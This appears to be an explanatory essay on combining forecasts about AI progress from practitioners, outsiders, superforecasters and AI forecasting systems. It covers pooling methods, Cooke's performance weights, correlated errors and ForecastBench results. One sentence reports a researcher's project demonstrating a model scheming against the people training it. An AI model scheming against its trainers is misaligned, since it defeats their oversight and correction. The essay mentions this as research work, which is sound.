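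Hickman also imagined someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. This person sees a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures contradict each other, because the cyberattack alone would contribute 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total estimate. The mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have noticed it if the person had said only that the risk was tiny and the attack unlikely.

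Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that a government shouldn't treat a 3% risk estimate as a measurement. That doesn't mean the risk is low, and one of their readers asked how they could be sure that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary if the probability was so uncertain. They also wrote that if they had to trust anyone's estimate, they would trust the forecasting experts', because past research showed that forecasting experts outperform domain experts. The evidence for this advantage is much weaker than they suggest, especially on AI.

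### What each kind of forecast takes

The four approaches conflict less when we ask what a forecaster has to know. Anyone who can extend a trend has a good start on forecasting benchmark scores a year or so ahead. Practical experience helps most in predicting departures from the trend. Greenblatt found that agents could do months' worth of programming when they could easily check their own work, because they wrote tests and kept correcting their mistakes until the tests passed. They did worse when a task required taste or a new idea. Someone who knew this could guess which scores would rise first. But even Greenblatt had expected agents' time horizon on easily checked tasks to be about 4 times longer than on METR's tasks, and now thinks it is about 20 times longer.

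Unpublished results also help, but mainly until the company releases the model. Sometimes settling a question about AI requires knowledge of a field other than deep learning, such as how hackers compete. When Cotra said that agents could do programming tasks that take experts several hours, a reader objected that agents were failing nearly all the cybersecurity challenges that had taken people more than 40 minutes to solve. Others replied that those times came from the fastest teams in a competition, and that an ordinary professional might need hours.

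Timelines depend more on how much computing power companies can buy and how long investors will pay for it. Much of the information about both is public. In early 2026 AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his central date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data from METR. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, also begins with company revenue, METR's graph and measures of capability. An outsider can follow all three, although somebody with technical skill had to run METR's tests.

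When good data exist, specialists and generalists tend to read them similarly. Astral Codex Ten notes that the XPT's two groups basically agreed on how much the climate would warm. AI timelines are harder because the trend might change if AI starts doing the research. Greenblatt thinks that agents that excelled only at programming tasks with checkable results would speed up AI research moderately, because most of it requires expensive experiments or good judgment about what to try. An economist who had never done such research would find that speedup hard to estimate. But people with this experience also disagree. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

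Forecasts of economic effects also depend on who will use the technology. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that artificial general intelligence will take less than 3 years to spread through society after someone builds it, and a 50% chance that it will take less than 10. Estimating this requires knowing how firms buy software, what regulators allow and who is liable for mistakes. Deep-learning practitioners' own experience may mislead them, because programmers have found far more use for AI agents than most other workers have.

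Forecasting catastrophe takes several kinds of knowledge. Deep-learning knowledge matters for judging whether training can reliably give a system the goals its makers intend, and whether tests would reveal a failure. One commenter on the XPT thought expertise counted for more in AI than in geopolitics, because most people have picked up a passable understanding of geopolitics from the news, but until recently few understood AI at all. Another answered that extinction by AI would involve a struggle between machines and people, so the forecast is partly about war and politics, and a software expert has no special knowledge of weapons. Both points seem fair. A philosopher can also check whether the steps of an argument support its conclusion, as Hickman's example shows, without being able to judge whether each step is true.

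A government can't decide what to do about AI risk from the probability alone. Two people who agree on a 1% risk of extinction can disagree about how much present benefit to give up to reduce it, and neither deep-learning knowledge nor forecasting skill will settle that disagreement.

### Taking each part from the right person

We can use this mixture of knowledge by dividing a forecast into parts. Suppose we want to know whether AI will do most bookkeeping by 2035. We ask a practitioner and an economist how likely AI is to be able to do the work by then and, if it can, how likely firms are to adopt it in time.

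| Source of the estimates | AI is capable | Firms adopt it, if it is capable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Economist | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Capability from the practitioner, adoption from the economist | 60% | 30% | 18% |

The practitioner's overall forecast is six times the economist's. If we trust each of them on their own subject, we get 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. The simple average of their forecasts is 31.5%, which is higher because it gives weight to the practitioner's guess about firms.

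The 18% is only as good as the assumption that the two parts fit together. The economist may be imagining software that can barely do the job, while the practitioner's 60% includes a chance of something much better. Suppose it consists of a 40% chance of barely adequate software and a 20% chance of software so good that it can install itself and train the staff. If the economist gives a 30% chance of adoption in the first case and 75% in the second, the answer becomes:

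0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.27

So the forecast rises from 18% to 27%, although neither person has changed their mind. Alexander raises the same possibility when he says a superintelligent AI might be very good at getting itself adopted. Whoever combines the estimates should therefore ask the economist about the systems the practitioner has in mind.

Timing can cause a similar error. If the practitioner expects the software to arrive late in 2034, firms would have only months to adopt it, but the economist may have assumed they would have several years. It's also a mistake to multiply by the economist's overall forecast of 9%, because that already includes her doubts about capability.

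In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates warns that averages can mislead when the probabilities in a long chain are themselves very uncertain. Suppose a disaster requires four steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, independently of the others. The average chance of disaster is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But that average comes mostly from the one case in 16 in which every step has a 95% chance, making disaster about 81% likely. In the other 15 cases, the chance is below 5%. The 6% is still the right figure for deciding whether to buy insurance, but it doesn't mean that the risk is probably about 6%.

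Sometimes we also can't tell who is better informed. For example, the date when AI might automate AI research depends both on what AI can do and on how a large organisation uses a new tool. If an engineer answered the first part and an economist the second, both would still be guessing about how the two parts interact.

### Inside information and reasons to shade the truth

Practitioners at leading companies see results that outsiders don't, but many of them also own shares in those companies. Getting that access sometimes requires a tie to the company. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt disclosed that he was working as a contractor at Anthropic so that he could use its models as employees do. His project was to demonstrate a model scheming against the people training it, which was unlikely to make the company look good, but he still depended on Anthropic for access.

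A strong motive to make a claim can make a well-informed person's statement weaker evidence than a less informed person's. Suppose investors like to hear that human-level AI is near, so an insider would say so 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. An outsider who knows less but has no such motive would say so 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Someone who starts out thinking the claim is 50% likely to be true should move to 60% after hearing it from the insider, and to 75% after hearing it from the outsider.

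The insider is more useful when she says that AI isn't near. Her statement should lower the listener's probability that AI is near from 50% to 20%, while the same statement from the outsider should lower it only to 33%. The insider's statement counts for more because she has information and is speaking against her interest.

Self-selection is harder to correct because the people affected by it are sincere. Optimists may be more likely to choose AI as a career, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that their colleagues then keep telling them AI can change the world. They think a similar process affects forecasters, since people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. But some people may have joined either group early because they noticed good evidence before others did.

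Outsiders also have careers and reputations to protect. A safety researcher paid by donors who worry about AI has a reason to find it dangerous, and a critic whose readers enjoy hearing that AI is overhyped has a reason to keep finding faults. Narayanan and Kapoor published a sceptical book, *AI Snake Oil*, in the same year as their essay. An economist who has published a low estimate of AI's effects would be embarrassed to raise it tenfold.

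Funders can also influence what outsiders say. The post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* asks whether anyone with power over large grants at Open Philanthropy before ChatGPT expected AI within 30 years or put the chance of disaster above 10%. It asks for evidence, so it doesn't establish that nobody did. But if a major funder did favour one view, researchers who wanted grants would have had a reason to share it, whether or not they had deep-learning experience.

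For both practitioners and outsiders, we can ask what they would lose by changing their minds and whether they held their views before they had anything to lose. Greenblatt's 6% estimate does fairly well on the first question. He contradicted a company that had given him access, and a safety researcher who wants people to act quickly gains little by telling them that an alarming forecast is probably wrong.

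## How should forecasts from insiders and outsiders be combined?

The simplest way to combine a practitioner's forecast with an outsider's is to average them with equal weights. Averaging often works well. In the XPT, for example, the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's. Knowing when unequal weights would do better, and how to set them, is harder.

### Averaging probabilities and averaging dates

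Suppose a practitioner gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2035 and a philosopher gives 2%. A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities, so with equal weights it gives 26%. A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds. The practitioner's odds are 1 to 1 and the philosopher's are 1 to 49, so with equal weights the pooled odds are:

√(1 × 1/49) = 1/7

That is a probability of 12.5%. The logarithmic pool is more sensitive to extreme confidence. If the philosopher lowered her forecast to 0.002%, the linear pool would fall only to 25%, but the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.4%. If she said 0%, the logarithmic pool would be 0% whatever the practitioner thought.

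The logarithmic pool does handle new evidence more consistently. Suppose both people learn of a result that is four times as likely if HLMI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't. The logarithmic pool rises to 36% whether the update comes before or after pooling. The linear pool rises to 44% if the update comes before pooling and to 58% if it comes after. The linear pool still seems safer for AI timelines, because some forecasters are probably far too confident and nobody knows which.

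Averaging dates is riskier than either kind of pool. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging their limits gives 5 to 6, a range both consider very unlikely. Similarly, if an engineer expects HLMI between 2028 and 2032 and a philosopher expects it between 2080 and 2100, averaging their limits gives 2054 to 2066. A linear pool of their probabilities would keep some probability on both of their ranges.

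### Weights from test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method he called the classical model, which weights experts by their performance. The organiser first asks the experts questions from their field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer. The organiser then gives each expert two scores.

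The calibration score measures how well the answers fit the expert's stated probabilities. On average, 5% of the answers should fall below the expert's range, 45% between its lower end and the median, 45% between the median and its upper end, and 5% above it. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a record at least as far from those percentages. On ten questions, an expert whose ranges contain every answer scores about 0.55. If misses fall equally on both sides, an expert with four misses scores 0.10, and one with eight scores 0.000005.

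The information score is higher for narrower ranges. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving their width. An expert's weight is then proportional to:

calibration score × information score

Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. Because calibration scores vary widely, one or two people often get nearly all the weight.

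Knowledge of a subject can earn weight under this system. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical college scored better than their students on both measures when the questions were technical. The two groups did not differ significantly on general knowledge. But reputation seems to be a poor substitute for the test. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting by experts "does not correlate with citations, status, or blue ribbons".

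### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

An early comparison in 45 studies tested performance weights on the same questions used to set them, so it could not show whether they would work on new ones. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80% of the questions in each study and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

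Those wins are on Cooke's own combined score. On calibration alone, the equally weighted forecasts did slightly better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for the performance-weighted ones. Performance weights won because they produced much narrower ranges. A reader who mainly wants to avoid false confidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

The gain from performance weights also depended on having at least one very good expert. The combined score with performance weights was about 2.1 times the score with equal weights when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times when it was below 0.5.

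Cooke and colleagues also measured how close the central estimates were to the truth. The typical error from simply averaging the experts' medians was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool's median and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool's median. (They call the first figure a 65% reduction in error, but going from 1.65 to 1 is a reduction of only 39%.) Most of the improvement therefore came from asking people for ranges and pooling those instead of averaging medians, which doesn't require judging who is the better expert.

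Some critics doubted that the weights improved forecasts. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. A later analysis of 40 studies by other researchers found no significant difference.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Both forecasts fit the record equally well, so each expert gets half the weight. If we remove a tail, the expert who expects heads fits the remaining tosses better and gets four times the other's weight. The pool then gives the removed tail a 32% chance, down from 50%. The reply is convincing about that test, though Cooke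 invented the method and co-wrote both papers that support it most strongly.

Performance scores can also be mostly luck. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, while many studies use about ten questions. Cooke and colleagues tested for luck by randomly reshuffling answers among the members of each panel. The real experts' scores differed far more than the shuffled ones, so at least some of the differences were persistent.

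For AI, a more serious problem is that one surprise can affect many test questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering questions whose outcomes shared a common cause. A test that should reject only 5% of such experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Twenty questions about language-model benchmarks would probably overlap at least as much. A forecaster who made one mistake about language models could therefore miss many questions and lose nearly all her weight.

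Outside Cooke's studies, equal weights are hard to beat. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), a paper on inflation surveys, uses them as its benchmark for that reason. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) tested performance weights on predictions of COVID-19 deaths in America. Performance weights improved combinations of computer models but made combinations of human forecasts worse. The pattern reversed when the researchers used a different method to fill in missing forecasts.

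### Rewarding people for what they add

A person can forecast badly alone and still improve a group's forecast. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, proposed weighting people by their contribution, the difference between the crowd's score with and without them. Anyone whose average contribution is zero or negative gets no weight.

Suppose nine practitioners give each of a series of events an 80% chance, one outsider gives each 20%, and 60% of the events happen. The outsider's average Brier score is 0.40 and each practitioner's is 0.28, so weights based on individual scores would favour the practitioners. But the outsider lowers the group's average forecast from 80% to 74%, which improves its Brier score from 0.28 to 0.26. She deserves a positive weight because the practitioners were overconfident and her forecasts moved the average closer to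 60%.

Budescu and Chen tested their method on 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 current events. It was more accurate than weighting everyone equally or by individual accuracy, and they found the same with economic forecasts from the European Central Bank. Chen says in slides for the Good Judgment Project that the method works best when some of the crowd have expertise from training or teamwork. The method has a weakness in a field with few scored questions. In the example above, an outsider who always said 20% out of stubbornness would get the same credit as one who understood why the practitioners were wrong.

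Another approach is to keep only a few forecasters with good records and weight them equally. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, recommend well-chosen groups of three to six. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* used data from fantasy football, in which millions of people pick imaginary teams of real players, and found that small groups chosen for their past results beat the larger crowd.

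But choosing those people takes many scored forecasts. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems*, finding elite geopolitical forecasters took thousands of participants, hundreds of questions and several years. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, so people often choose a small group by reputation. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) found that, in simulated votes, weighting voters by how competent they seemed to others was less accurate than using the best possible weights, though often not by much.

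### A hundred forecasters who are worth two

Averaging helps because people's mistakes partly cancel out, but mistakes that everyone shares don't. Suppose *n* people estimate the year when HLMI will arrive. Their errors average zero, each has variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The variance of the group's average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

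[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

If *m* people made completely independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal shows how many independent forecasters the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If the correlation *r* between forecasters' errors is 0.5, 100 forecasters are worth 100/50.5, or about two independent ones. Adding a million more would barely help, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here. Ten people with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 5.3, so they would be more useful than the hundred if they were individually as accurate.

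Nobody can measure the correlation between forecasters' errors about HLMI until it arrives, but that correlation could easily be high among practitioners who extrapolate from the same graphs, or among philosophers who have all read *Superintelligence*.

### When a less accurate forecaster helps

Now suppose the practitioner's error has a standard deviation of 10 years and the outsider's has one of 15. Neither tends to be too early or too late. If the outsider's weight is *w* and the practitioner's is 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is:

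(1 − *w*)² × 10² + *w*² × 15² + 2*w*(1 − *w*) × *r* × 10 × 15

The weight that makes this as small as possible is:

*w* = (10² − *r* × 10 × 15) / (10² + 15² − 2*r* × 10 × 15)

| Correlation between their errors | Best weight on the outsider | Standard deviation with the best weight | Standard deviation with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 8.3 years | 9.0 years |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 9.0 years | 9.8 years |
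| 0.67 | 0 | 10.0 years | 11.5 years |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 9.8 years | 11.9 years |

At a correlation of 0.2, even equal weights give a slightly lower standard deviation than the practitioner's 10. Any weight from 0.1 to 0.4 on the outsider keeps the combined forecast's standard deviation below 9.5, so the exact weight doesn't matter much. This is one reason equal weights are hard to beat, since estimating better ones offers only a small gain and risks getting them wrong.

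If the correlation between their errors is 0.67, the outsider's forecast adds nothing to the practitioner's. At 0.8, she mostly makes his mistakes on a larger scale, so the gap between their forecasts suggests which way he is wrong. If he says 2040 and she says 2050, he is probably a little too late, and the best estimate is about 2038, which gives her forecast a negative weight. In practice, nobody knows the correlation well enough to rely on a negative weight, and zero is more sensible. However, *Towards Group Learning* found that ruling out negative weights made its simulated votes moderately less accurate.

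When many practitioners' forecasts are already being averaged, adding an outsider can help more than adding another practitioner. If the errors of 100 practitioners each have a standard deviation of 10 years and a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 7.1 years. Another practitioner of the same kind would leave it at 7.1. An outsider whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 15 years would reduce it to 6.4 if given the optimal weight of 18%. Equal weighting would give the outsider only 1%.

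But that 18% depends on her errors being independent of the practitioners'. If the correlation between her errors and each practitioner's were just 0.34, her best weight would be zero. The correlation may well be higher than that for an outsider who forms her view by reading what practitioners post online. She would add more by using evidence they tend to ignore, such as how long firms took to adopt earlier technologies.

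Having independent errors isn't enough either. Someone who picks dates almost at random might have independent errors with a standard deviation of 50 years, but she would deserve only 4% of the weight when combined with a single practitioner. The formulas also assume that nobody is biased. If practitioners' forecasts are all five years too early because optimists choose AI as a career, averaging more of them won't remove that bias. An outsider with the opposite bias could then help more than the formulas suggest.

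### What four surprises should do to the weights

We can also adjust weights as forecasts resolve. Suppose we start out equally inclined to trust the XPT's domain experts and its superforecasters on AI progress. Bayes' rule tells us to multiply those even odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two groups gave to what happened. For the four AI outcomes that the Forecasting Research Institute scored (MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and Olympiad gold), the ratios are:

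2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

If the four outcomes were independent, the odds would now be 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, giving them about 98% of the weight. But all four happened because language models improved quickly. In the extreme case, AI winning Olympiad gold would guarantee that it also reached the other three scores. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of gold alone, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. That ratio is only 3.7 to 1, which would give the experts 79% of the weight.

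The right figure is probably between those two, and nearer to 3.7. Suppose the experts give a new AI milestone a 40% chance and the superforecasters give it 10%. Equal weights give a combined forecast of 25%, odds of 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favor give 34%, and odds of 65 to 1 give 40%. The 65 to 1 odds, which count one surprise four times, would leave the superforecasters with almost no influence on the forecast.

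Neither group did well on these four questions, so a reader should suspect that the reweighted forecast is still too low. The odds shouldn't be applied to other subjects, such as climate technology, where the superforecasters were more accurate. They don't measure the value of deep-learning experience either, because many of the XPT's AI experts may have been outsiders.

### Forecasters with records and no credentials

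AI forecasting systems have no degrees or jobs, but they can build a record of scored forecasts within months. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them on ForecastBench, a continuing series of questions about real events. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar sites.

The institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and uses a model to combine forecasts from several other language models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

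Forecasters who are "statistically indistinguishable" may still differ in accuracy. For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data were compatible with no difference, but also with a modest difference in either direction. The institute warns that its human forecasts date from 2024, so it has to compare them statistically with AI forecasts on different questions. It has promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

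Warren Hatch's company, Good Judgment, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. It also noted that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but its point about the old baseline is fair. Conversely, a reader of an earlier ForecastBench post complained that the post favoured the humans by comparing a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters.

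Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how much forecasters added to the market prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by submitting the price they were shown. None did clearly better after he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and their market score rests on only 57 questions.

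A system that copies the market can have an excellent record and still add nothing to a pool that already includes the market price. Ten systems built on the same language model can have the same problem, because their errors are probably highly correlated. Anyone who adds an AI forecast to a group should therefore check how accurate it is when it disagrees with the others.

In a Financial Times comparison of US interest-rate forecasts, an AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its output, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, Good Judgment's superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while the market put the probability at a little over 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one correct forecast is very weak evidence that their estimate was better than the market's.

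In September 2026, AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions covered only four months. Before the tournament ended, a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups wrote in Telling the Future (2026) that such results were more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

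### Can AI systems forecast AI?

A good record over four months may not carry over to forecasts of HLMI. Developers can have a system practise on past events by giving it only the information available at the time, but a modern language model may already know how the last few decades turned out. Some superforecasters also doubt that ForecastBench measures the right skill. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment quotes people who expected AI to win on the benchmark soon because access to data helps on many questions, and because one of many systems would eventually win by chance.

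Forecasters are particularly weak at predicting AI progress. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. His recent example is a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous mathematics problems) that year. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, which may work badly when progress is this fast. But some researchers think the misses amount to one large correlated error, as in the XPT, and expect later forecasts to be more accurate.

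Alexander asked staff at the Forecasting Research Institute whether telling an AI system to assume a fast-timelines view would help. They said the system would raise all its AI estimates without working out what that view implied. About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another, and they did much worse than on ordinary questions. The institute is now studying forecasts of cause and effect with a computer strategy game, because researchers can replay a game with one decision changed.

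If superforecasters and AI systems both start from historical rates, they will tend to make the same mistakes about AI progress, and combining their forecasts will improve accuracy less than you would expect from their separate records. Once one of them has been given weight, an engineer with a worse overall record could deserve more weight than the other if she reasons from something else, such as how AI performance has improved with computing power.
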